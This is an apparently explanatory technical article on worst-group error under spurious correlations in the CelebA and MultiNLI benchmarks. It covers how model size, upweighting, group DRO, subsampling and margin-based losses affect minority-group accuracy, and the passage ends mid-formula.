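# Worst-group error on CelebA and MultiNLI and the effect of model size

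## The two benchmarks and how worst-group error is measured

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of labels. Its developers usually judge it by average accuracy, the share of test examples it labels correctly. A classifier with high average accuracy can still fail on a rare kind of example. One common reason is that the model relies on a spurious correlation, in which a feature, called the spurious attribute, goes with the label in the training data but does not determine it. CelebA, an image dataset, and MultiNLI, a text dataset, have become standard tests of this problem, and researchers have used both to study whether larger models fail less. Some found that larger models do worse on the rare examples, some that larger pretrained models do no worse and sometimes better, and some that the result depends on whether training gives each label equal weight.

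In CelebA, the task is to decide whether the person in a photograph has blond hair. Very few of the men in the collection are blond, so a model can treat signs of maleness as evidence against blondness and rarely be wrong, but it misclassifies the blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The people who wrote the contradicting sentences often used words such as "no" and "never", so a model can learn to link negation with contradiction. In an invented example, "Nobody bought bread at the bakery that day" follows from "The bakery stayed shut all day", but a model that has learned to link "nobody" with contradiction will tend to label the pair a contradiction.

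### Groups and worst-group error

To measure this kind of failure, researchers divide the data by label and by spurious attribute. In the notation of Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, each example has an input x, a label y and a spurious attribute a, and it belongs to the group g = (y, a). Blond men form one group, blond women another. Two labels and two attribute values give four groups, and three labels give six. The error on a group is the share of its examples that the model h labels wrongly, and the worst-group error is the highest of these rates:

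$$\varepsilon_g = P(h(x) \neq y \mid g), \qquad \varepsilon_{wg} = \max_g \varepsilon_g$$

Many papers report worst-group accuracy instead, which is 100% minus this figure. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, write the average error in the same terms, as a weighted sum in which each group counts by its share w of the training data:

$$\varepsilon = \sum_g w_g \, \varepsilon_g$$

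A group that makes up 1% of the data adds at most one percentage point to the average error, even if the model misclassifies every example in it. Worst-group error is the highest error rate of any group, so it gives small groups the same weight as large ones.

The model never receives the attribute a as an input. The evaluator uses it to sort the test examples before counting mistakes. Some training methods use group labels, but ordinary training does not.

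The worst group is whichever group has the highest error, so it can differ between models and may not be the smallest group. On CelebA it tends to be blond men, who are also the rarest group. On MultiNLI it tends not to be the rarest group, as Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) observed for standard models in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*.

### CelebA

*Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Ziwei Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced CelebA, a dataset for training models to recognise facial attributes. It contains 202,599 images of 10,177 people, according to *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022). A professional labelling company marked each image true or false for forty attributes, such as "pointy nose" and "wearing hat". The company's labelling instructions are unpublished, and some of the labels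 are wrong. The official split puts all images of a person in the same part (training, validation or test), so a model cannot label test images correctly by recognising a face from training.

The benchmark version dates from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They took the attribute "blond hair" as the label and "male" as the spurious attribute, and kept the official split with its 162,770 training images. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, list the size of every group:

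| CelebA group | Training | Validation | Test | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not blond, female | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 | 44.0% |
| Not blond, male | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 | 41.1% |
| Blond, female | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 | 14.1% |
| Blond, male | 1,387 | 182 | 180 | 0.9% |

Gender predicts hair colour better for men than for women. In the training set, about 24% of the women are blond, compared with 2% of the men. Gender alone is useless as a classifier here because the best guess for both sexes is "not blond", which is right 85% of the time. The harm comes when a model combines gender with real evidence about hair. A model that read hair colour perfectly in women but answered "not blond" for every man would be right on 99.1% of the training images and wrong on all 1,387 blond men.

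Real models are less extreme, but for the same reason a model can be about 95% accurate on average while misclassifying most of the blond men. The labels are also uneven overall, with nearly six non-blond images for each blond one.

### MultiNLI

MultiNLI is a dataset of about 433,000 sentence pairs for natural language inference. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced it in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. The first sentence of each pair, the premise, comes from existing sources in ten genres, including telephone calls, travel guides, government documents and fiction. The task is to predict how the second sentence, the hypothesis, relates to the premise. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if it could be either.

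Williams and colleagues hired 387 crowd workers to write the hypotheses. Workers saw one premise at a time and wrote three sentences, one to fit each label. For non-fiction premises, the contradiction had to be "definitely incorrect about the situation or event in the line". This procedure gives equal numbers of the three labels almost automatically, so MultiNLI lacks the label imbalance of CelebA. Four more workers then labeled each development and test pair again, and the majority of the five labels became the gold label. Training pairs did not get this check and keep the label the writer was asked to fit.

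A worker who needs to write a false sentence quickly can negate the premise. In one premise, a speaker on the telephone recalls that someone else had noticed a thing and that it was really funny, and the worker's contradiction reads "No one noticed and it wasn't funny at all." To measure how much such habits reveal about the label, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. They used fastText, a simple text classifier that looks only at which words and word pairs occur. Without the premise, the classifier should do little better than always guessing the most common label, which gets about 35%. On MultiNLI, it got 53.9% on test pairs from the same genres as the training data and 52.3% on pairs from other genres. It got 67.0% on SNLI, an older dataset collected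 in the same way from image captions.

To find the words responsible, they computed the pointwise mutual information of each word with each label:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{class}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{class})}{p(\text{word})\, p(\text{class})}$$

The quantity is high when a word appears with one label much more often than expected by chance. Adding 100 to the raw counts first kept very rare words from topping the list by accident. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction. Vague words such as "some" and "various" were associated with entailment, and "because" with neutral, probably since making up a reason is an easy way to add something that might or might not be true. Even the most common of the five words most closely tied to contradiction in MultiNLI occurs in only 7.6% of the contradictions.

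Full inference models, which see the premise, also benefit from these artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues called a test pair "easy" if fastText classified it correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" otherwise. On MultiNLI pairs from the genres it was trained on, the best of the three models they tested scored 87.6% on the easy pairs and 64.1% on the hard ones. Part of that difference may not come from artifacts, since a pair can be easy for several reasons at once.

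They also warned against deleting the easy pairs. If every contradiction containing "no" were removed, the word would appear mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, and a model could exploit that pattern instead. The problem lies in the proportions of the data rather than in any individual sentence pair, so it makes sense to score each group separately.

The problem remains when a language model replaces the crowd workers. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) repeated the hypothesis-only test on hypotheses written by language models. A BERT classifier trained on human-written SNLI hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on hypotheses from GPT-4. GPT-4's hypotheses apparently contain the same patterns that crowd workers left in 2015, in a more regular form.

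To measure worst-group error on MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues in 2019 represented negation as a yes-or-no attribute, based on whether the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Combining this attribute with the three labels gives six groups. The word list leaves out "not" and its contractions. For instance, one of the original examples pairs the premise "Met my first girlfriend that way" with the hypothesis "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later." The hypothesis uses negation to contradict the premise, but the benchmark classes it as having no negation word. Worst-group error will therefore largely fail to reflect a model's reliance on "didn't".

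Sagawa and colleagues also had to redo the MultiNLI split. The official version has 392,702 pairs in the training set and 20,000 each in the development and test sets. Its test labels are secret, and the online leaderboard returns only one overall score for submitted predictions, so researchers can't compute an error rate for each group. The development labels are public, but that set would contain only about 150 entailments with a negation word if it matched the rates in the full data. Sagawa and colleagues therefore pooled the training and development sets, dropped the pairs without a majority label, shuffled the remaining 412,349 and split them 50-20-30 into training, validation and test sets. The new test set has 886 entailments with a negation word.

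The resulting training set has 206,175 pairs, little more than half the official size, so results on this version are not comparable with leaderboard scores. Each premise comes with up to three hypotheses, so a random shuffle of pairs can put the same premise in more than one part, which the official split prevents.

| MultiNLI group | Training | Validation | Test | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
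| Contradiction, no negation word | 57,498 | 22,814 | 34,597 | 27.9% |
| Contradiction, negation word | 11,158 | 4,634 | 6,655 | 5.4% |
| Entailment, no negation word | 67,376 | 26,949 | 40,496 | 32.7% |
| Entailment, negation word | 1,521 | 613 | 886 | 0.7% |
| Neutral, no negation word | 66,630 | 26,655 | 39,930 | 32.3% |
| Neutral, negation word | 1,992 | 797 | 1,148 | 1.0% |

In these counts, again from LaBonte and colleagues, 11,158 of the 14,671 training hypotheses with a negation word, or 76%, are contradictions, compared with 33% expected by chance. But only 7% of hypotheses contain one of the four negation words, and 84% of contradictions contain none. A model that answered "contradiction" whenever it saw a negation word and "entailment" otherwise would be right on 38% of the training pairs, compared with 33% for always giving the same answer. So the negation cue accounts for only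 a small part of what fastText could learn from the hypotheses. The cue is also weaker than the one in CelebA, where being a man predicts the label 98% of the time. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy should therefore be smaller on MultiNLI.

Papers on these two datasets often add a third, Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues made in 2019 by pasting birds cut out of photographs onto land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images, and the smallest group is 56 waterbirds on land.

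### Ordinary training and model size

The baseline in nearly all of this work is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the technical name for ordinary training. A loss function ℓ assigns each prediction a penalty, which is larger the less probability the model gives to the correct label. Training then adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the average penalty over all n training examples as small as possible:

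$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

This formula does not include groups. Each blond man counts as much as any other person, so blond men together carry 0.9% of the weight. The objective also does not penalise reliance on a spurious attribute in itself. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that regression models face a trade-off between test loss and how closely their output follows the spurious feature. On this account, ERM picks up the spurious feature because some reliance on it can lower the loss, as long as the test data resemble the training data.

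A model interpolates when it fits every training example. Researchers call a model overparameterised when it is large enough to do this, and they often use the word for models well past that size. Large networks routinely interpolate and still do well on average on test examples, which is one reason developers came to favour them.

The two main dimensions of a network's size are width, the number of units (or channels, in an image network) in each layer, and depth, the number of layers. Sagawa and colleagues in 2020 varied only width, from 1 to 96, in a ten-layer ResNet, a standard type of image network. More often, researchers compare ready-made models from one family, which can differ in both width and depth. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 have equal widths and differ only in depth. ResNet-50 has more layers than ResNet-34 and four times as many channels at each stage, while ResNet-101 and ResNet-152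 only add layers. In BERT, a family of language models from Google, the smallest version has 2 layers of 128 units and 4.4 million parameters, and the Base version has 12 layers of 768 units and 109 million parameters. Researchers therefore cannot separate the effects of width and depth from a trend across the BERT family.

Most of these models are also pretrained. Their developers first train them on a large general dataset, such as the labelled photographs of ImageNet for a ResNet or books and English Wikipedia for BERT. Researchers then fine-tune them by continuing to train them on CelebA or MultiNLI. A model can instead start from random parameters and learn about faces or sentences only from the benchmark. When a larger pretrained model does better, it may be because of its size or because it learned more from the pretraining data.

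### The gap in ordinarily trained models

Sagawa and colleagues in 2019 supplied the figures that later work starts from. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on CelebA and a pretrained BERT Base on MultiNLI with ERM and standard settings, and continued until the models had fitted the training data almost completely. Even on the worst group, training accuracy was 99.9% on both datasets. On the test data it was a different matter:

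| Dataset and model | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 94.8% | 41.1% | 58.9% |
| MultiNLI, BERT Base | 82.5% | 65.7% | 34.3% |

The models had fitted the blond men in the training set but could not recognise new ones. Fitting the training set more thoroughly could not fix this failure to generalise, because almost nothing was left to fit. The same paper also tested group DRO, an objective from earlier work that minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss.

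The CelebA test set has 180 images of blond men, so an accuracy of 41.1% on this group means 74 right and 106 wrong. The model made roughly 1,040 mistakes on the whole test set of 19,962 images, about nine in ten of them on images outside this group. On MultiNLI, the worst group probably accounted for an even smaller share of the mistakes. If it was neutral pairs with a negation word, the usual case according to Jones and colleagues, it contributed about 390 of some 21,600. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how model size affects worst-group error, since a change in size could remove hundreds of errors elsewhere and leave the worst group unchanged, or the reverse.

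The gap has persisted since 2019. A ResNet-50 baseline in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) reached 95.6% average accuracy on CelebA but only 47.2% on the worst group. The same paper also reports a test with the two attributes swapped, so that the model predicted gender and hair colour was the spurious attribute. Worst-group accuracy rose to 87.2%, although the images and the four groups were the same. A small group is evidently not enough to produce a large gap. Presumably gender is easy to read from a face, so the model gains little from using hair colour, whereas hair colour is often hard to judge, so the model relies on gender when it is unclear.

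Researchers still use both benchmarks in their 2019 form. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) has the same groups and validation counts, including the 182 blond men. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) uses CelebA's worst-group accuracy to test whether scale helps models that link images to text.

Figures from different papers are hard to compare because there is no standard point in training at which to measure worst-group error, and it can swing from one pass through the data (an epoch) to the next. Sagawa and colleagues measured the baselines above at the end of a fixed training schedule. In a second comparison, they searched over regularisation strengths and stopping times and kept the model with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. ERM's worst-group accuracy was then 47.8% on CelebA, almost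 seven points higher, and 66.4% on MultiNLI. That selection requires group labels for the validation set, which a developer may not have. Pham and colleagues average each group's error over the last ten epochs to reduce noise, and LaBonte and colleagues train without early stopping. A five-point difference between papers on CelebA may be due only to the stopping rule. Comparisons of model sizes within one paper avoid this problem if every model is trained and selected in the same way.

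### Why size might help, and why it might hurt

Larger models might reduce worst-group error, since average test accuracy rises steadily with model size in the ResNet and BERT families, as in many others. Pham and colleagues also cite evidence that larger models overfit less even on small datasets, and the blond men in CelebA are in effect a small dataset inside a large one. If a larger model needs fewer examples to learn what blond hair looks like on a man, 1,387 may be enough where a smaller model would need more.

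Pretraining strengthens the argument. A large pretrained network may already represent hair colour separately from the rest of the face, which would make it less likely to rely on gender. For text, Pham and colleagues cite earlier findings that pretrained language models resist spurious correlations better, and that how much better depends on the number of counterexamples in the training data. MultiNLI has 3,513 counterexamples, which are the entailed and neutral pairs with a negation word. None of this guarantees low error on the worst group, because the optimism is based on averages, and the worst group has too few errors to change them noticeably.

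In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues gave a reason to expect larger models to have higher worst-group error, which is that they can memorise more of the training data. Suppose that training upweights the minority groups, so that a mistake on a blond man adds far more to the loss than a mistake on anyone else. A small model cannot memorise individual photographs. If it used the rule "men are not blond", it would get the blond men wrong and its loss would be high, so it has to learn to use hair, which works for both sexes. A large model can use the rule and memorise the exceptions by whatever details set each photograph apart. Its training error is zero whether it does this or uses hair, so the training data no longer force it to prefer hair over gender. The memorised details don't help it classify a blond man it has not seen.

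Sagawa and colleagues propose that training a large model favours the solution that leaves fewer examples to memorise. For the 68,261 men in CelebA, the gender rule leaves 1,387 exceptions, the blond men. A rule based on hair leaves every man whose hair colour is hard to make out or whose label is wrong. If these men outnumber the blond men, the gender rule leaves fewer examples to memorise, and a larger model will do worse on the worst group even as its average accuracy improves.

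The argument depends on the upweighting. Under plain ERM, blond men carry 0.9% of the weight, so misclassifying them adds very little to a small model's average loss, and training pushes a small model no harder than a large one to learn what their hair looks like.

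## The case that larger models do worse on the worst group

The evidence for this view begins with regularisation, the general name for measures that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. In 2019, a year before they varied model size, Sagawa and colleagues tested whether group DRO could repair the failure on blond men. Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

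Here n_g is the number of training examples in group g. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it while the group's loss is high, so mistakes on that group have more influence on the next update.

On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with both ERM and group DRO. On MultiNLI, group DRO raised it only from 65.7% to 66.4%. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so it is already close to optimal under both objectives. On Waterbirds, however, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9%, even though both networks fitted the training data perfectly. The objective can evidently influence which perfect fit a network reaches.

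Sagawa and colleagues then kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, in two ways. The first was an L2 penalty, which penalizes large parameter values by adding λ‖θ‖² to the loss. On CelebA they raised λ from the usual 0.0001 to 0.1. The second was early stopping, which ends training after a small number of epochs.

| Worst-group accuracy on CelebA | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
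|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |

Regularisation alone made ERM worse on the worst group, because the network now had to get some training examples wrong, and errors on blond men raised the average loss least. Group DRO prevents this, and once the network could no longer memorise the training set, its accuracy on the worst group in training carried over to the test set. Average accuracy fell by one to three points. On MultiNLI, a stronger L2 penalty did not help BERT, but early stopping brought group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 77.7%, against 66.0% for ERM.

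Upweighting fixes the group weights in advance, while group DRO adjusts them during training. With the best regularisation and stopping time for each method, upweighting reached 83.3% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, compared with 47.8% for ERM and 88.9% for group DRO. On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, slightly below ERM's 66.4%, apparently because it overemphasised the rarest group.

On CelebA, a correction for small groups worked only when the network could not fit all the training data. A larger network can fit more of the data, so the same correction should work less well.

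### The experiment on width

In 2020 Sagawa and colleagues tested this by changing the size of the network. They trained every network on an upweighted loss, in which each example counts in inverse proportion to its group's share p̂ of the training data:

$$\hat{R}_{\text{reweight}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\hat{p}_{g_i}} \, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

All four CelebA groups then carry the same total weight, and a mistake on a blond man counts about 52 times as much as one on a non-blond woman. The networks were ten-layer ResNets with widths from 1 to 96, trained for 50 epochs with the usual weak L2 penalty. They presumably started from random parameters, since ready-made pretrained networks do not come in these widths.

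The narrowest network, with width 1, had the lowest worst-group test error, 25.6%, and misclassified 12.4% of its worst group in training. As width grew, training error fell to zero and average test error also fell, but worst-group test error rose above 60%. Blond men were the worst group for the networks that fitted all the training data. These networks correctly classified all 1,387 blond men in the training set but misclassified more than 108 of the 180 in the test set.

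Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern on Waterbirds with a different kind of model. They passed each image through a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18, multiplied the output by a random matrix, set negative values to zero, and trained a logistic regression on the resulting numbers, called random features. They varied the model's size by changing the number of random features from 1 to 10,000. The lowest worst-group error, 26.6%, came at 90 features, where the model still misclassified some training images. No model with zero training error had a worst-group error below 42.4%.

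The result holds for upweighted training. When Sagawa and colleagues repeated the experiment with ERM, worst-group error was high at every size, above 50% at all widths on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds. Average error kept falling as size increased, down to 4.6% on CelebA at width 96. In this experiment, increasing size cancelled the benefit of upweighting, so large upweighted networks had roughly the same worst-group error as ERM networks of any size.

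Under ERM, which normally uses cross-entropy (CE) loss, performance was as poor in small networks as in large ones, so this is not a finding about ordinary training. Kini, Paraskevas and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, come close to describing it as one when they credit the paper with reporting "poor CE performance under overparameterization".

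The experiment also varied only width, not depth, and did not include MultiNLI, where upweighting had already failed in 2019 at a single model size. With regularisation at λ = 0.1, the wide networks improved greatly on CelebA, although a small one still gave the best result. On Waterbirds, larger models did better under the same penalty. The 83.3% that upweighting reached in 2019 came from a regularised ResNet-50, which was far larger than the width-1 network and scored nine points higher. That ResNet-50 was pretrained, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that upweighting does not always fail in a large network.

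### When does size hurt?

To find out which properties of the data produce the effect, Sagawa and colleagues built a synthetic dataset in which they could control them. Each example has a label y and a spurious attribute a, both either 1 or −1. The input consists of 100 core features, which depend on the label, and 100 spurious features, which depend on the attribute:

$$x_{\text{core}} \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mathbf{1}, \sigma_{\text{core}}^2 I), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \mid a \sim \mathcal{N}(a\mathbf{1}, \sigma_{\text{spu}}^2 I)$$

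Each core feature is a noisy copy of the label y, and each spurious feature is a noisy copy of the attribute a. The attribute equals the label in the majority groups and is its opposite in the minority groups. The majority fraction, p_maj, is the share of training examples in the majority groups. The spurious-core information ratio, σ²_core/σ²_spu, is high when the spurious features are much less noisy than the core ones.

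The default setting had 3,000 training examples, a majority fraction of 0.9, σ²_core of 100 and σ²_spu of 1. The average of the 100 core features has the opposite sign to the label about 16% of the time, while the average of the spurious features gives the attribute almost without error. The attribute is therefore far easier to predict than the label, but the two disagree in one training example in ten.

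Random-features models with upweighting behaved on this data much as they had on Waterbirds. The best worst-group error was 28.5%, from a small model, while large models levelled off at about 55%. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious features with pure noise, a large model had the lowest worst-group error, so the spurious features were what had made large models worse. When they set the majority fraction to 0.5, large models beat all the small ones, and small models also lost their advantage when the information ratio was below 1. Larger models therefore did worse only when the majority was large and the spurious features were less noisy than the core features.

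How closely CelebA fits this design is debatable. Blond hair is correlated with being female, so the groups in which attribute and label agree are blond women and non-blond men. They make up only 55% of the training set, because the largest group, non-blond women, goes against the correlation. The synthetic data also have two small groups, while CelebA has one. The resemblance is much closer among men alone, because 98% of them are not blond.

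### Why upweighting stops working

In small models, upweighting changes which mistakes the model makes. A model that fits the training data perfectly has no training mistakes to change, but this doesn't explain why upweighting has no influence on which of the many perfect fits the model reaches. The reason is known exactly for linear models.

Suppose that a linear classifier w can separate the training data, so that every example has a positive margin m = y(w · x). The logistic loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−m)), which is close to e^(−m) once m is large. Multiplying w by a bigger number increases all the margins and lowers the loss, so training without a penalty keeps enlarging w indefinitely. Now give one example a weight of c. Its loss becomes

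$$c \, e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log c)}$$

The weight has the same effect as subtracting log c from the margin. For c = 52, the ratio on CelebA, that is about 4. A difference of 4 matters when the margins are around 5, but the margins grow without limit and the 4 stays fixed. In the end, the direction of w depends only on the examples with the smallest margins, and training converges to the max-margin classifier, the one whose smallest margin is as large as possible for its length:

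$$\hat{w} = \arg\max_{\|w\|=1} \min_i \, y_i (w \cdot x_i)$$

This formula does not include the example weights, so ERM and upweighting lead to the same classifier. In a model too small to separate the data, the losses never approach zero, so the weights still affect the classifier.

The equivalence describes the end of training, but weights do matter before then. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) show this for rare classes in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. Under the ordinary loss, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but the two rare ones only by step 183. With the rare digits upweighted, it learned all the distinctions together by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, both versions end at the same solution, and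 the weights change only the order in which the model learns. They studied rare classes and not spurious attributes, but the result suggests that early stopping helped in 2019 because it ended training while the group weights still had an effect.

### Counting what each rule has to memorise

Sagawa and colleagues propose that large models are biased towards memorising few examples. This bias can determine which perfect fit a large linear model reaches, since the weights on the training examples do not. A small worked example with the same proportions as their synthetic data shows how the bias can favour the spurious feature.

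In an illustrative training set of 900 majority and 100 minority examples, the spurious feature shows the attribute without noise, and the core feature points to the wrong label 15.9% of the time. A model that follows the spurious feature gets all 900 majority examples right and has to memorise the 100 minority ones. A model that follows the core feature has to memorise about 159 of the 1,000 examples. The spurious rule needs less memorisation, but it will be wrong on every new minority example, while the core rule would be wrong on only 15.9% of them.

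| Training set | Memorised under the spurious rule | Memorised under the core rule |
|---|---|---|
| 900 majority, 100 minority | 100 | about 159 |
| 100 majority, 100 minority | 100 | about 32 |

Upweighting leaves the first row unchanged because it neither adds nor removes examples. Subsampling the majority to 100 examples gives the second row. The spurious rule still has 100 exceptions, but the core rule now has only 32, so the preference flips to the core rule. Cutting the majority to about 530 examples would be enough to flip it.

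The example is simplified. It assumes a classifier uses only one of the rules, when a real one can put some weight on each feature, and it counts only outright errors.

### From counting to a theorem

Sagawa and colleagues made the argument precise in a linear model with one core feature, one spurious feature and N noise features, which carry no information about the label but let the model memorise examples. Each example's noise vector has a squared length of about σ²_noise, however large N is. When N is large, the noise vectors of any two examples are nearly perpendicular, so adding a multiple α of one example's noise vector to the model's weights changes its output on that example and barely affects its output on the others.

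The max-margin classifier has the same direction as the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1:

$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i (w \cdot x_i) \geq 1 \ \text{for all } i$$

Memorising an example increases this vector's squared length by about α²σ²_noise, so a preference for short vectors is roughly a preference for little memorisation.

Proposition 1 puts an upper limit on the cost of the spurious rule. The proof constructs a classifier that ignores the core feature and gives the spurious feature a weight of 1.3125. The theorem's conditions keep the spurious feature within 0.2 of the attribute, so every majority example gets a margin of at least 0.8 × 1.3125 = 1.05 and needs no memorising. On a minority example the same weight pushes the margin down to −1.575 at worst. The noise features have to make up the difference, and setting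 their contribution at 2.61 is enough. The total cost depends on the number of minority examples, for some constants γ₁ and γ₂:

$$\|w^{\text{use-spu}}\|^2 \leq \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2 \, n_{\min}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

Proposition 2 gives a lower limit for any classifier that ignores the spurious feature. The core feature is noisy in every group, so a fixed fraction of all n training examples falls short of the margin and needs memorising:

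$$\|w^{\text{use-core}}\|^2 \geq \frac{\gamma_3 \, n}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

If the minority is a small enough part of n, the spurious rule gives the shorter vector. These two cases are extremes, and the full proof covers the classifiers in between. It shows that the classifier with the shortest vector memorises at most one in 200 majority examples, and that any classifier memorising so few must rely heavily on the spurious feature.

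Theorem 1 then compares a very large model with a very small one. With enough noise features, the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability, which is worse than guessing. The conditions are

$$p_{\text{maj}} \geq 1 - \tfrac{1}{2001}, \quad \sigma_{\text{core}}^2 \geq 1, \quad \sigma_{\text{spu}}^2 \leq \frac{1}{16 \log (100\, n_{\text{maj}})}, \quad \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 \leq \frac{n_{\text{maj}}}{600^2}, \quad n_{\min} \geq 100$$

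With no noise features, a model trained with upweighting has a worst-group error below 1/4. This half of the theorem assumes unlimited data, a noiseless spurious feature, σ²_core equal to 1 and a majority fraction of 1 − 1/2001.

The theorem's conditions are strong. The smallest case they allow has 100 minority examples and 200,000 majority ones, with a spurious feature whose standard deviation is about 0.06. That is 2,000 majority examples for each minority one, while CelebA has 48 other men for every blond man. The simulations suggest that much milder imbalance is enough, since the effect appeared when one example in ten was from the minority, but the theorem does not prove that. It also does not show that error rises steadily with model size, because it covers only the two ends of the size range. Its model is given the core and spurious features, while a neural network has to learn them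 from pixels or words.

Sagawa and colleagues also point out that their analysis traces reliance on the spurious feature to its lower noise. In real data, the core feature might be perfectly reliable but harder to compute.

### Subsampling

If the counting argument is right, removing majority examples should work where upweighting fails. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on CelebA by keeping all 1,387 blond men and drawing 1,387 examples at random from each of the other groups. That left 5,548 images, 3.4% of the training set. They trained on this subset with the ordinary average loss, for 500 epochs instead of 50 because each epoch was much shorter.

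Larger networks now had lower worst-group error instead of higher, and their average error was also lower. The same happened on Waterbirds and the synthetic data. A large network trained on the CelebA subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best network trained with upweighting on all the images. Their average errors were almost equal, at 11.1% and 11.3%.

This is the strongest evidence for the mechanism, because the memorisation argument correctly predicted that subsampling would beat upweighting for large networks, whereas earlier work on imbalanced data had found upweighting at least as good. It also shows that size alone does not cause the harm, since size hurt under one way of balancing the groups and helped under another. However, the average error with subsampling was 11.1%, more than twice the 4.6% that the widest ERM network reached on the full data.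 Subsampling also balances the labels along with the groups, so we cannot tell from this experiment which of the two produced the effect, a question later researchers have taken up.

The advantage of subsampling probably belongs to models that can fit all their training data. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, analysed a linear final layer, retrained on data it cannot separate, with a rare class in place of a rare group. In this setting weighting beats subsampling, because it keeps all the data, but the right weight depends on the size of the model. Let δ be the number of inputs to the layer divided by the number of retraining examples, and π₊ and π₋ the shares of the rare and the common class. With squared loss, the weight that equalises the two error rates is

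$$\tilde{\rho} = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left( \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} - 1 \right) \frac{\delta}{2\pi_+ - \delta}$$

If the rare class makes up 20% of the data, the standard weight is 80/20 = 4. At δ = 0.2, the formula gives a weight of 7. As δ approaches 0.4, the required weight goes to infinity, and beyond 0.4 no weight can equalise the errors. In this setting, weighting gradually becomes less effective as the model grows, and it becomes completely ineffective long before the model has as many parameters as examples.

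### Losses that still work in large models

If the trouble is that weights lose their effect, a different change to the loss might keep its effect. Kini and colleagues proposed one in 2021, the vector-scaling loss. For a label y of 1 or −1 and a model output f(x), it is

$$\ell_{\text{VS}} = \omega_g \log\left(1 + e^{\iota_g} \, e^{-\Delta_g \, y f(x)}\right)$$

Each group g has its own weight ω, additive term ι and multiplier Δ. The weight shifts the margin by a constant, as shown above, and so does the additive term, so both become negligible as the margins grow. The multiplier scales the margin, so its effect never becomes negligible. A group with Δ = 0.1 needs a margin ten times as large as a group with Δ = 1 to reach the same loss. Kini and colleagues proved that, on separable data, a linear model trained this way converges to a classifier whose margins follow the multipliers, regardless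 of ω and ι. Small multipliers slow the learning of rare groups at the start of training, which the additive terms are meant to offset.

They tested the loss on Waterbirds with a pretrained ResNet-50 and 300 epochs of training. Worst-group accuracy was 68.1% with the ordinary loss, 70.1% with additive terms only and 76.7% with the full vector-scaling loss. Multipliers combined with group DRO reached 79.9%. These changes to the loss improved accuracy for networks trained far past the point where regularised methods stop, but regularised group DRO had already reached 84.6% in 2019. They did not run the group experiments on CelebA or MultiNLI.

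The Gaussian model that Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, analysed is close to the one in Sagawa and colleagues' simulations. They set each group's multiplier in proportion to its share of the training data. The worst-group error of the resulting linear classifier is then at most

$$Q\!\left( \frac{c R_+}{\sqrt{d}} \right)$$

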